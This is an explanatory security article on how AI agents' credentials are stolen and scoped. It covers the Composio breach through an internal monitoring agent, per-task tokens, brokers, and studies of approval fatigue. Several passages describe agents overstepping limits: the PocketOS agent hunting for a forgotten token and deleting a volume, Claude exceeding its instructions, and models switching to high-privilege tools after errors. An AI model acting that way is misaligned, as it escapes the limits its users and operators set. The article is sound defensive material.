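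According to Composio's incident report (2026), an attacker tried many exploits before getting into an internal AI agent that monitored the company's systems and reported faults in its connectors. Through the agent, the attacker gained access to the systems that automatically repair faulty connectors, added malicious tool definitions, and eventually ran code in the sandbox where Composio carries out tool calls. Composio does not say whether the attacker used prompt injection to control the agent.

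Composio lists 5,001 leaked GitHub connections and about 40 connections to other services, including 12 to Gmail. Some of the 40 were Composio's own test accounts. The leaked connections were about 0.3% of all active connections, which implies that Composio held well over a million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache containing 5,241 of the API keys that customers use to call Composio. These keys could matter as much as the tokens, because Composio's API could return the raw access tokens for connected accounts until the company blocked this after the attack.

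The stolen connections also helped the attacker inside Composio, where one leaked GitHub token gave access to production code. The attacker could also use some employees' Gmail tokens to receive emailed sign-in links and enter secondary systems. Composio's own report puts the start of the attack at the monitoring agent, while Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain*, written by someone at Material Security, treats a stolen OAuth token as the start.

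Composio says it revoked every connection on its leaked list immediately, though it gives no exact time. It also revoked tokens for about 100 other types of connection as a precaution. It began deleting customers' older API keys at 11 p.m. on 23 May, almost three days after the first suspicious GitHub activity mentioned in its advice to customers. For most connections that used an API key from another service, Composio could not cancel the key, so users had to cancel it themselves.

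In *Two questions every security review asks us* (September 2026), Composio's O'Leary says that in the current design neither the customer's application nor the model ever receives a token, and that an administrator can limit which tools each session may use. An agent therefore can't reveal the token, though an injected instruction can still make it misuse the permitted tools. Composio still needs the token wherever it makes the request, and in May the attacker was running code in that part of the system. Composio now runs each call in its own temporary container, which should limit how many tokens such code could reach.

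### How the four thefts compare

| Case | Entry | Tokens stolen | Reach | Time to revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, August 2025 | Salesloft's GitHub account, then Drift's cloud environment | OAuth access and refresh tokens | More than 700 organisations potentially affected | 12 days after first known misuse for Salesforce; about 19 for Drift Email |
| Klue, June 2026 | GitHub token left active after a 2022 pilot | OAuth access and refresh tokens | More than a dozen organisations confirmed | About one day according to Klue, two according to Datadog |
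| Vercel, disclosed April 2026 | Context.ai's cloud environment | OAuth token for a Vercel employee's Google account | The employee's accounts, Vercel's systems and some customers' keys | Not published |
| Composio, May 2026 | Internal AI monitoring agent | Mostly GitHub OAuth tokens, perhaps also customers' API keys | About 5,040 connections known to have leaked | "Immediately" for those connections; almost three days for older API keys |

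The Composio theft is the only case in which an attacker is known to have made an agent act, and that agent was the company's own maintenance agent rather than a customer's. In the Drift and Vercel cases, people had connected an AI product, but the thieves used its stored tokens directly. The Klue theft involved only stored tokens. Of the four thefts of customers' tokens, a perfectly obedient agent would have prevented only the one at Composio, and only if it had been the company's maintenance agent.

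### Approving a connection

The person responsible for an account should work through these steps before anyone connects an agent to the online service. The steps use Minutes as the example.

1. Find out who holds the token. The name on the product may not be the answer, because many vendors use another company to manage connections. Users of an agent platform called Hyperagent had tokens at Composio, and Context.ai also relied on an outside service for its agents' connections. Dana's company should ask Minutes where it stores the refresh token, who can read it, and whether its API ever returns it. If the agent can connect directly from Dana's machine, the vendor may not need a stored token at all.

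2. Approve the narrowest scope that works. Minutes needs to read Dana's calendar, so she should refuse a request to change events or read her mail. If the service has no suitable scope, the company can connect a separate user with limited access. This does restrict a thief. Datadog saw some of the Klue attacker's queries fail because the connected account lacked permission to read certain records. Narrow scopes still leave whatever the application is allowed to read, so the company should also remove passwords and keys from those records.

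3. Set an expiry date. A short-lived access token offers little protection if the thief also has the refresh token, as the Drift and Klue attackers did. The company should therefore limit the life of the refresh token or the whole grant where the service allows it. Otherwise, someone should put a date in the calendar for withdrawing it. Microsoft's tool flags applications that have been inactive for 90 days but still have permissions, which is a reasonable point to remove them. A pilot should end with its credentials revoked.

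4. Limit the networks that can use the token. If Minutes always connects from a few known addresses, the company can tell the service to refuse requests from anywhere else, provided the service supports this. Larsen and colleagues list Tor, an anonymity network, among the sources of the Drift attack, and such a rule would have blocked those requests. It would not stop a thief who sends requests through the vendor's own systems. It can also block honest users. After Composio limited customers' keys to addresses they had recently used, it warned that people on a VPN might find a valid key refused.

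5. Write down how to revoke access. The record should name the page where an administrator can withdraw the grant, the people who can reach it, and any API keys that need separate treatment. Disconnecting an account in the AI application may not be enough. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) warns that its own disconnect button removes the credential from Hyperagent but leaves the access in place at the other service. Composio's default is similar. Deleting an account there stops further calls through Composio, but it asks the provider to revoke the token only if the developer has chosen that option.

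6. Test the revocation before real use. Dana can connect a test account containing one harmless event and ask Minutes to read it. An administrator then withdraws the grant at Google, without touching the connection in Minutes, and Dana adds a second event and asks again. If Minutes can read the new event, the old access token may still be valid, so she should keep trying until it fails and note how long that took. She should then reconnect the account, use the disconnect button in Minutes, and check whether the grant still appears at Google. A vendor that uses API keys needs a separate test, in which the owner deletes the key at the service.

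The drill can't show whether the vendor has kept copies of the data. Composio, for example, keeps the full contents of requests and responses in its logs for up to a year by default, although customers can turn this off for new calls. The company should ask the vendor what it keeps at the first step.

If a vendor reports a theft, the company should withdraw the grant first and investigate afterwards. It should then search the service's logs for the whole period in which the token was exposed, which may be longer than the vendor first estimated. Composio advised users to check GitHub activity from 1:05 a.m. Pacific time on 21 May, but Hyperagent later said that the exposure of other tokens may have begun about two hours earlier. The company should also replace any password or key in the exposed data.

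### Letting the company's identity provider decide

This procedure only works if employees follow it, and the Vercel employee could grant "Allow All" without asking anyone. Administrators can restrict which outside applications users may approve in Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, but they must do so separately on each platform. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to MCP, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that handles its employees' sign-ins. Okta offers the underlying method as Cross App Access.

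Suppose Dana's company has approved her AI application for reading bug reports in Tracker. The connection then works as follows:

1. Dana signs in to the AI application with her company account. The identity provider gives the application a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application returns this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to Tracker's MCP server with the scope `issues:read`.
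3. The identity provider checks the company's rules for Dana, the application, Tracker and the scope. If the rules forbid the connection, it refuses and the process stops.
4. If the rules allow it, the identity provider issues a signed grant that is valid for a few minutes.
5. The application presents the grant to Tracker's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token for Tracker's MCP server.
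6. The application sends this token with its requests, as in the ordinary flow.

With some fields left out, the decoded grant might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "client_id": "agent-app",
  "resource": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

Here `iss` is the company's identity provider, and `aud` is Tracker's authorization server, the only party that should accept the grant. The `client_id` identifies the only application that should be able to use the grant. Tracker must have agreed in advance to trust the company's identity provider, but it can still refuse the request or issue a narrower token.

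Dana never sees a consent page for Tracker, so she can't approve too much by mistake. An administrator can also stop new connections for everyone from one place. When the access token expires, the application can ask the identity provider for another grant, so the vendor doesn't need to store a refresh token for Tracker. But the application may keep a longer-lived credential for the identity provider. A thief who stole both that credential and the application's secret might be able to get tokens for every service the company had approved.

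The method works only if the AI application, the identity provider and the service's authorization server all support it. A company should therefore test each combination it plans to use. It should also block the older ways of connecting, because an employee who can still click "allow" or paste in an API key can bypass the new rules. The method does not cover most local MCP servers.

A rule of this kind could have prevented the Vercel employee's grant to Context.ai, if Google had accepted grants of this type and Vercel had blocked ordinary ones. It would have protected Drift's and Klue's customers less, because they would presumably have approved those vendors anyway. The identity provider also approves an application for a person regardless of the task. If Dana's application is allowed to write to Tracker because she sometimes closes bugs, it can get write permission even when she asks only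 for a summary.

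## Issuing a credential for each task

A per-task credential ties permission to the task as well as to the person and the application. When Dana asks for a summary, the agent gets a credential that can only read, even if an hour earlier it had one that could write. A system other than the agent has to create the credential, enforce its limits and invalidate it.

### The sequence

Most of the parts already exist, and several recent proposals combine them in much the same order. The most detailed account of the issuing service is by Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*. It is an internet draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. Applied to Dana's summary, the steps are:

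1. The agent's application proves which program it is. An identity service checks the machine and the running process, then gives the application a short-lived certificate.
2. The system registers the task. The entry names Dana, the repository, the operation and a time limit.
3. A policy service fixes the permissions by comparing the task with rules the owner has already set. It may grant less than the application requested.
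4. An issuer creates a credential with those permissions and an expiry time.
5. GitHub checks each request against the credential and refuses anything outside its limits.
6. The credential ends when the agent finishes or the time runs out, whichever comes first.
7. A log records the task, the decision, the credential's limits and how it ended.

For the first step, Hartman uses SPIFFE, a common format for naming programs. The name includes the user and the session, and the certificate lasts an hour by default. This replaces the static API key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) calls such keys an antipattern because they don't identify the agent and are hard to replace. But the check only establishes which program is running, so an agent that has just read a malicious issue will still pass it. The check also depends on control of the machines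 involved, and an outside service can't inspect Dana's laptop. South (2025) points out this dependence in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used sign-in standards.

The proposals differ on who registers the task. In Hartman's design, the agent writes the request. The sample request is for 60 seconds of access to post a summary in one Slack channel. Parkinson and colleagues have the issuer open a session when the owner starts a task, so the agent can't open a new one to escape its history. Their arrangement is safer. If an agent can register tasks, an injected instruction can make it register one that Dana never requested, and the policy service might approve it because the rules allow that kind of task.

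### Which parts have to be trusted

Parkinson and colleagues trust the issuer, the stored rules, the services' own access checks and a log that nobody can rewrite. They treat the model, everything in its context, its sub-agents and its MCP servers as potentially hostile. They distrust the agent because anything it reads may redirect it, and because it can make serious mistakes even without an attacker. The limits on its credential therefore have to hold whatever it tries to do.

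Kasselman and colleagues go further and say that the model must not have access to credentials. The application can hold them and attach them to requests, but an agent that can run commands may still find them.

Hartman divides the trusted service into two components. One approves requests and never handles credentials, while the other handles credentials and acts only on signed approvals. An attacker who breaks into the first component can't read the stored keys, but one who also controls an agent can approve that agent's requests and receive working tokens.

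In Hartman's scheme, low-risk requests go through automatically, a person approves moderate ones on their phone, and destructive ones also require a security key or similar check. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the authorization server has to record the approval as a grant; clicking "yes" in the agent's own application is not enough. Without that record, the only evidence that Dana agreed would come from software that the agent may be able to influence.

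The person approving a moderate-risk request sees the reason the agent gives for it, so an injected agent can use that text to try to persuade them. Hartman overlooks this, concluding that a compromised agent gains nothing from clever wording because the policy service must ignore the text. Parkinson and colleagues propose the better rule of building the explanation only from facts the issuer holds, such as the task and the permissions requested.

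### Acting as Dana or for Dana

A narrow credential can still hide who used it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, any service that receives the token can't tell the agent from Dana. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her. Either kind of token can be narrow and short-lived, so an impersonation token may limit the damage while everything the agent does is still attributed to Dana.

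South wants delegation to replace impersonation, mainly because today's logs often can't separate an agent's actions from its user's. Token exchange can produce either. To get a delegation token for Tracker, the application sends its authorization server a token for Dana (the subject) and one for the agent (the actor):

```
POST /token
Host: login.tracker.example

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
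&subject_token=DANAS_TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=AGENTS_TOKEN
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https://mcp.tracker.example
&scope=issues:read
```

The example leaves out the web encoding and the application's own sign-in. That sign-in matters, because without it anyone who stole Dana's token could exchange it for others. If the server agrees to the request, the decoded token might contain:

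```
{
  "iss": "https://login.tracker.example",
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": { "sub": "issue-agent/session-4821" },
  "aud": "https://mcp.tracker.example",
  "scope": "issues:read",
  "exp": 1796472600
}
```

The `sub` field names Dana and `act` names the agent. The token expires at 12:10 UTC on 5 December 2026. If the application left out the actor token, the result would be an impersonation token.

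An application should make a separate exchange for each service, because if it requests two scopes at two services together, it is asking for both scopes at each service. It should also choose a short lifetime for the new token, because the exchange doesn't link it to the original token. If Dana withdraws the original, the new token may keep working until it expires, unless the authorization server has its own way to cancel it.

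When an agent passes work to a sub-agent, the new token can list the earlier agent inside the `act` field. Services must not use these earlier names when they decide what to allow, so a false name can mislead an investigator without changing anyone's access. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes how a compromised program between the two agents could submit a subject token from one job with an actor token from another. The server would then sign a token that describes a delegation nobody made.

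Jones and colleagues define an optional `may_act` field, which can be used in Dana's token to identify the party allowed to act for her. An authorization server that checks this field would reject an unrelated agent, but might not detect that the right agent's token came from the wrong job. The issuer can detect this by comparing both tokens with the registered task.

The agent's name also needs to be where services can find it. Kasselman and colleagues put it in `client_id`, the field for the application, whereas South suggests `act` or another field, `azp`. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because the existing standards don't define a consistent one. Until services use the same format, a company should check what each one writes to its log.

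### Temporary access to repositories, clouds and databases

Many services have their own way to create a temporary credential. On GitHub, an administrator registers a GitHub App and installs it on chosen repositories with chosen permissions. The issuer holds the app's private key and uses it to request an installation token. For Dana's summary, the main part of the request is:

```
POST /app/installations/INSTALLATION_ID/access_tokens

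{
  "repositories": ["pacman"],
  "permissions": { "issues": "read" }
}
```

GitHub won't issue a token with more access than the app was given at installation. But if the request omits `repositories`, the token covers every repository in the installation, and if it omits `permissions`, the token gets all the app's permissions. The issuer should therefore refuse to send a request that lacks either field.

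The GitHub token expires after one hour, so its expiry alone doesn't enforce a ten-minute limit. The issuer has to either revoke it early through GitHub's API or keep it out of the agent's reach and stop using it after ten minutes.

An installation token also identifies the app instead of Dana. Anyone reading GitHub's log can tell the agent's work from hers, but the issuer has to record that the agent was working for her. GitHub doesn't check whether Dana may open the repository, since she isn't the one signing in. The issuer must check, or the app becomes a shared account that lets one employee read another's files.

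Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, uses roles. A role is a set of permissions that an approved caller can take on for a limited time. The caller uses an operation called AssumeRole to get temporary keys and can attach a session policy to narrow them further. If Dana asks an agent to examine one day's logs, the session policy could be:

```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
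    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::company-logs/2026-12-05/*"
  }]
}
```

The temporary keys can normally do only what both the role and the session policy permit. Even if the role can read all the company's files and delete servers, this session can only read files in one folder. If the role can't read that folder, the session policy doesn't grant access to it. The issuer must make the AssumeRole call, because an agent that could make it could also leave out the session policy.

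AssumeRole sessions last at least 15 minutes. An administrator can cut them off sooner by adding a rule that rejects sessions started before a certain time, but this stops every session using that role, including other people's.

A database can provide a new account for each task. Dana's inventory included a shared login that can change every table. If the agent only needs to count orders, the issuer can use its own administrator account to create a temporary user in PostgreSQL:

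```
CREATE ROLE task_4821 LOGIN PASSWORD '...'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-05 12:10+00';
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO task_4821;
```

The agent can now read the `orders` table but not change it. The new account also has every permission the database grants to all users, so an administrator should review those permissions first. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores and issues secrets, can create such accounts on request and remove them afterwards.

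The expiry time applies only to the password. If the agent connects at 12:09, that connection can stay open past 12:10, so the issuer has to close it as well as remove the account. The separate user name makes the database's log clearer, because it identifies one task instead of a login that the whole team shares.

### Binding a token to a key

Most of these temporary credentials still work for anyone who copies them. An issuer can prevent this by using a standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) to tie a token to a cryptographic key.

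The agent's application first creates a public key and a matching private key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the issuer, which puts a fingerprint of it in the token. For every request, the application uses the private key to sign a short message containing the operation and the web address. The service checks the token, then checks that the signature comes from the key pair identified by the fingerprint. A thief who finds the token in a log can't produce the signature without the private key, so the service refuses the request.

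Key binding works only if the thief doesn't also get the private key. A secure chip can prevent the key from being copied, as Kasselman and colleagues note, but malicious software on the machine may still be able to get signatures from the chip. Key binding would have protected the tokens stored at Drift only if the thieves could not also reach the keys. It also can't stop an agent hijacked by prompt injection, because the agent's application signs the agent's requests as usual.

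The service also has to check the signature, because a service that treats the token as an ordinary bearer token will accept a stolen copy. Hartman places a broker in front of services that don't check. The broker checks the signature, then adds the real credential and forwards the request.

### A short-lived token or a broker

A broker can give the agent's application a temporary token for the service, or it can keep the credential and make the requests itself. Hartman also describes a last resort for older services, in which the broker hands over the real key and cancels it afterwards.

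| | Short-lived token | Broker makes the requests | Real key, cancelled afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the application holds | A working credential for a limited time | A pass that works only at the broker | The long-lived key |
| What the service must offer | Temporary tokens with suitable limits | Nothing new | A way to cancel keys |
| Effect on speed | One extra step at the start | An extra step for every request | Little |
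| If the broker fails during the task | The token works until it expires | The agent stops | The key may remain valid |

Hartman recommends short-lived tokens wherever a service supports them, because the broker then doesn't have to handle all the traffic. Sweeney prefers that agents never receive the underlying credential. In Sweeney's design, the agent's application gets a signed token listing permitted operations, and a delegation server carries them out. Sweeney argues that this removes the confused-deputy problem for credential theft. It does make the real credential harder to steal, but the server becomes the deputy and will carry out any permitted operation that a stranger's text leads the agent to request.

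Whether to give the application a token or use a broker depends on the service and on what else the agent can do. GitHub's tokens are narrow enough that giving one to the application is reasonable when the task is a summary. A broker is worth the extra step if a service offers only broad keys, or if the agent can run commands on the machine where the application keeps its token. A broker can also refuse individual requests that the credential would permit.

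Neither arrangement helps if the agent can bypass it. Hartman wants the network to block direct connections from the agent to any service behind the broker. That works if the broker makes the requests, but it conflicts with the recommended design, in which the application calls the service directly. That design needs a network filter that lets a request through only if it carries a token from the broker. Hartman lists such a filter as an option, but a company would have to build or buy one that can read encrypted traffic. The company should also compare the service's log with the broker's to find requests made with a credential from outside the system.

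### Where the proposals stand

Token exchange is an established IETF specification, but the designs for agents are still drafts. The draft with the most support is the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, whose authors include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta. An IETF working group on identity for software has adopted it and is developing it under a new name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which may still change a lot.

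Hartman's draft has had less success. Its only version was valid until 30 September 2026, and by late August no working group had taken it up. Sweeney's draft is also an individual submission and is valid until 29 January 2027. Sweeney calls Hartman's draft the closest in design to this one, and adds rules for sub-agents, consent and revocation. Several dozen other individual drafts cover agents' identity and delegation. One of them, which South cited as a model for acting on a user's behalf, expired in February 2026.

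A company that needs per-task credentials now should therefore build on token exchange and the temporary credentials its services issue. Hartman's draft is still useful as a design, but few services are likely to support its message formats.

### One repository, read only, ten minutes

Dana's request to summarize the open issues can now go through the whole sequence. Her company has installed a GitHub App on her 50 repositories, and the issuer keeps the app's private key on a separate machine.

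At noon, Dana asks for the summary. The application proves its identity, and the system registers task 4821 for one repository. A rule allows reading issues there for up to ten minutes, so the policy service approves the task automatically. The issuer checks that Dana can open the repository, then requests the installation token shown earlier. The MCP server uses the token to fetch the issues. If an issue contains an instruction to read a private repository and the agent follows it, GitHub refuses the request. The issuer cancels the token at 12:10, or sooner if the application reports that the task is finished.

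The log entry might be:

```
{
  "task": "4821",
  "requested_by": "dana",
  "agent": "issue-agent/session-4821",
  "resource": "github.com/dana/pacman",
  "permission": "issues:read",
  "decision": "approved automatically, rule 12",
  "issued": "2026-12-05T12:00:00Z",
  "ended": "2026-12-05T12:10:00Z",
  "reason": "time limit, token cancelled"
}
```

This covers most of what Kasselman and colleagues require in an audit record, but they also want the risk signals behind the decision and an ID that links the entry to later requests. Hartman adds that neither the policy service nor the issuer should be able to alter old entries, and that the issuer should stop creating credentials if the log is unavailable.

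On the exposure measure (resources × weight × hours), this task scores 1 × 1 × 10/60, or about 0.17.

| Credential | Repositories | Weight | Hours valid | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static token, read and write everywhere for 90 days | 50 | 4 | 2,160 | 432,000 |
| Installation token left to expire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installation token cancelled after ten minutes | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The static token's exposure is about 2.6 million times greater. Limiting the token to one repository accounts for a factor of 50, and removing write access for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of 12,960 comes from the shorter time the token is valid. If the issuer fails to cancel the token, its exposure rises to 1, still far below the static token's.

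The comparison overstates the benefit of the per-task credential, because the static token would serve all of Dana's tasks for 90 days and the new one serves a single task. If she requested 20 such summaries a day, the 1,800 tokens issued over the 90 days would have a combined exposure of 300. The static token's exposure would still be 1,440 times greater, which is a fairer estimate of the benefit for that amount of work.

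The total also assumes that the agent can't reach any other credentials, so Dana has to revoke the classic token and keep the agent away from her `gh` login. If she leaves the old token in the configuration file, the agent's exposure is slightly higher than before.

An agent fixing a failing build needs more access, but only for part of the job. In a simulated example by Parkinson and colleagues, an agent reads the code for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six, then gives up both permissions. This has an exposure of 0.5 by the simple measure. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would raise the exposure to 1.33. The timings are invented to illustrate the method.

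### Services without narrow permissions

Many services offer nothing like GitHub's installation token, but a broker can add the missing limits. For PocketOS, a broker could have held the broad token, accepted requests to change domains and refused requests to delete volumes. South describes a similar gateway that checks a detailed token from the agent and replaces it with the simple API key an older service requires.

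The broker has to understand the service's requests well enough to do this. Checking the web address is enough for some services, but others use the same address for reading, writing and deletion, and specify the operation in the body of the request. The company then has to write rules for each service and update them when the service changes. If the service adds a new kind of deletion and the broker forwards anything it doesn't recognise, the agent can delete data despite the limit. The broker should accept only operations on an approved list, even though some legitimate requests will then fail until somebody updates the list.

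A browser agent is harder to restrict because it looks like an ordinary signed-in user, and the broker may have no API request to examine. South considers it nearly impossible for a website to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Giving the agent a separate account with limited access is more practical, if the website offers one.

### Tasks that outlast their credentials

An agent may need hours to move a large project to a new version of a programming language, so a ten-minute token would expire before the agent finished. In Hartman's design, the application can't extend the token and must request another, so the policy service can check the task again. The broker, not the agent, keeps the long-lived credential needed to get new tokens.

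Requiring an agent to renew its credential is useful only if the service can refuse. If the service approves every renewal automatically, an agent hijacked by prompt injection can keep its access for as long as the task appears to be running. A limit on the whole task, such as four hours or 20 renewals, helps. Dividing the work into stages helps more, because the agent can give up access to the old code before it receives permission to publish the new version.

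A credential can also expire partway through a task, for example after the agent has changed half the files. The application should request a new token before the old one expires and be able to resume interrupted work safely. If a service can't undo or repeat an operation, the agent may need a longer-lived credential for that stage.

Dana may be asleep when a renewal needs her approval. An OAuth extension called CIBA sends the request to her phone while the agent continues with other work, but Kasselman and colleagues say it isn't well suited to approvals in the middle of a task. By default, Hartman's broker refuses a request that goes unanswered for five minutes, which is safe but could stop an overnight job until morning.

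### Delay

Creating a credential takes time, and a slow system encourages people to go back to static tokens. Hartman expects an automatic decision in under ten milliseconds, though this is a design figure not based on a measurement. Even if the decision took 50 times longer, Dana would hardly notice the half-second delay in a task that lasts minutes. A short-lived token adds this delay once, while a broker that forwards every request adds a small delay each time, which could noticeably slow an agent that makes thousands of small requests.

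Waiting for a person to approve a request is far slower. The system can reduce the delay by approving routine, low-risk tasks automatically, but each rule that allows this also lets an injected agent obtain something without anyone looking. If every request goes to a person, people start approving them without reading them. Hartman suggests limiting the number of requests and occasionally sending a harmless one that looks suspicious to see whether the approver is paying attention, though neither measure removes the problem.

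An outage causes a more serious delay. If the policy service, the issuer or the log stops working, Hartman's system issues no new credentials, so every agent that needs one has to wait. In an emergency, two people together can bypass the policy service for 30 minutes, and the company must review the case afterwards. Under pressure, someone may instead save a static key "just in case", and the agent could find it later, as the PocketOS agent found a forgotten token.

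### The broker as a target

A broker collects credentials that used to be scattered across many machines. In the running example, its GitHub App can reach all 50 repositories and may be able to write to them. The broker's exposure over 90 days is then 432,000, the same as the old token's. Per-task credentials remove that exposure from the agent but not from the company.

This can be a good tradeoff, because the broker doesn't read issues posted by strangers or run commands chosen by a model. The company can keep its master keys in special hardware and give few people access. Hartman also has the broker erase each key from memory after use, and stores fake credentials beside the real ones to trigger an alert if anyone tries a fake.

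Hartman concedes that these measures leave one risk. The broker must handle the real credential when it creates a token, and an attacker who controls the broker at that moment can copy the credential. Composio was also a broker, and its attacker ran code in the environment where it used customers' tokens. Hartman cites LiteLLM as a warning. Companies use this program to reach many AI providers, and it holds their keys. In March 2026, attackers added credential-stealing code to LiteLLM's software packages and took credentials linked to an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. The code also searched the rest of each machine for passwords and keys, so some of those credentials came from outside LiteLLM's own store.

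The company can reduce the loss by using several brokers, each holding one department's credentials, and by giving the GitHub App only the permissions its tasks need. Outsourcing the broker doesn't reduce the loss, because the provider then holds many companies' credentials.

Hartman's claim that the same security holds on a single laptop is too strong. If the broker and an agent that can run commands share Dana's account, the agent may be able to read the broker's files or, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, its environment variables. At a minimum, a home user needs to run the agent in a separate account or container that can't access the broker's storage.

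### Misuse before the credential ends

A credential's permissions matter more than its expiry time, because an agent can do harm well within ten minutes. Railway deleted PocketOS's volume in nine seconds, and a request to copy a private file may take less than one.

For a task such as deleting an old volume, the issuer can name the exact volume in the credential if the service supports this. If it doesn't, a broker can check the volume's ID or ask Dana to approve each deletion.

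South suggests limiting the number of operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. An agent whose credential allows three deletions can't delete a hundred volumes, however quickly it works. For repeated actions, this limit works better than a time limit, but it offers little protection if the first deletion is disastrous.

The issuer can also monitor how the agent uses its credential and cancel it if something looks wrong. That might stop an agent that starts reading hundreds of files while writing a short summary. Cancelling will often be too late to prevent a single harmful request, and some services accept a cancelled token for a while because they store the results of earlier checks. A broker that makes the requests for the agent can stop immediately, but it can't take back requests it has already sent. It also can't determine whether a permitted request reflects Dana's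 wishes or a stranger's, so it needs her approval before it sends a request that can't be undone.

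## Deciding which permissions a task needs

An issuer can perfectly enforce a limit that is wrong for the task. In the running example, someone had to decide that summarizing issues requires permission to read issues in one repository, which was easy because the request named both the repository and the operation. But if Dana asks an agent to "get the next release ready", the agent might need to change code, publish a package or only write a list of changes.

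Any way of deciding can go wrong in two directions. An over-grant gives the task a permission it doesn't need, which an injected instruction or a mistake can then use. An under-grant withholds a permission the task does need, so the agent has to stop or ask for more. There are four main methods:

| Method | Who decides, and when | Result for Dana's issue summary | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
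| Fixed role | An administrator, once for each department or job | The agent can do whatever a developer's agent may do | Too broad for most tasks |
| User approval | The user, each time the agent asks | Dana clicks "allow" | People stop reading the requests |
| Prediction | A program, from the task description, before work starts | The agent can read issues | Some predictions are wrong |
| Growth during the work | Rules and sometimes a person, as needs appear | The agent starts with reading and must request anything else | A hijacked agent can make requests too |

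Most companies assign employees' access by role, because adjusting it for every task would take up another person's time. Roles are predictable and easy to audit, so they remain useful as an outer limit on an agent's permissions. The other methods are meant to select narrower permissions within that limit.

### What people approve

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default before it ran most commands or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

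A careful user will approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

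The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so people working on their own systems may do better. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. Still, the decline during a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because nearly every request is harmless.

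Many users avoid the prompts by approving commands in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that does this for some shell commands, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

People seem to consider larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those plans were probably just poor solutions, so the rejection rate doesn't measure attention to security. But it's a reason to show Dana one list of permissions for the whole task instead of interrupting her 30 times.

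Anthropic's automatic check uses a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A program that predicts permissions from a request has the same difficulty, because it also has to infer how much the user meant to allow.

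### What agents choose for themselves

A company could instead give the agent a broad set of permissions and trust it to use the least powerful tool that works. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether agents do this. They wrote 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, any one of which could complete it. Three of the tools were ordinary, and three had more power than the task needed.

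In one scenario, an agent has to change an employee's manager. It can do this through the normal personnel system, which checks the change and notifies people, or by writing directly to the employee database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a maintenance outage. The agent has five turns to retry, switch tools or stop.

Six of the eleven models, in more than 30% of scenarios, used a high-privilege tool before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

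Agents turned to powerful tools mostly after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, the PocketOS agent looked for another token after it ran into a credential mismatch.

These rates may be too low, because the test stops counting uses of powerful tools once the agent has tried all three ordinary tools, even though each would have worked on a second attempt. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios and counted with and without this cutoff. Kimi K2.5 used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones in 18.0% of scenarios, but used one at some point in 87.3%.

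However, the tools and errors were simulated, and few real agents have three needlessly powerful alternatives for every job. The models are also no longer the newest. *FORTIS* (2026) tested ten models, including the later GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a related problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes the *FORTIS* result as substantial over-privilege.

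General safety training may not stop agents from using powerful tools too early. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Early use of powerful tools fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed at this habit worked better, but Qwen3-8B's rate was still 27%. An agent therefore shouldn't be given a permission on the assumption that it won't use it.

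### Predicting permissions from the task

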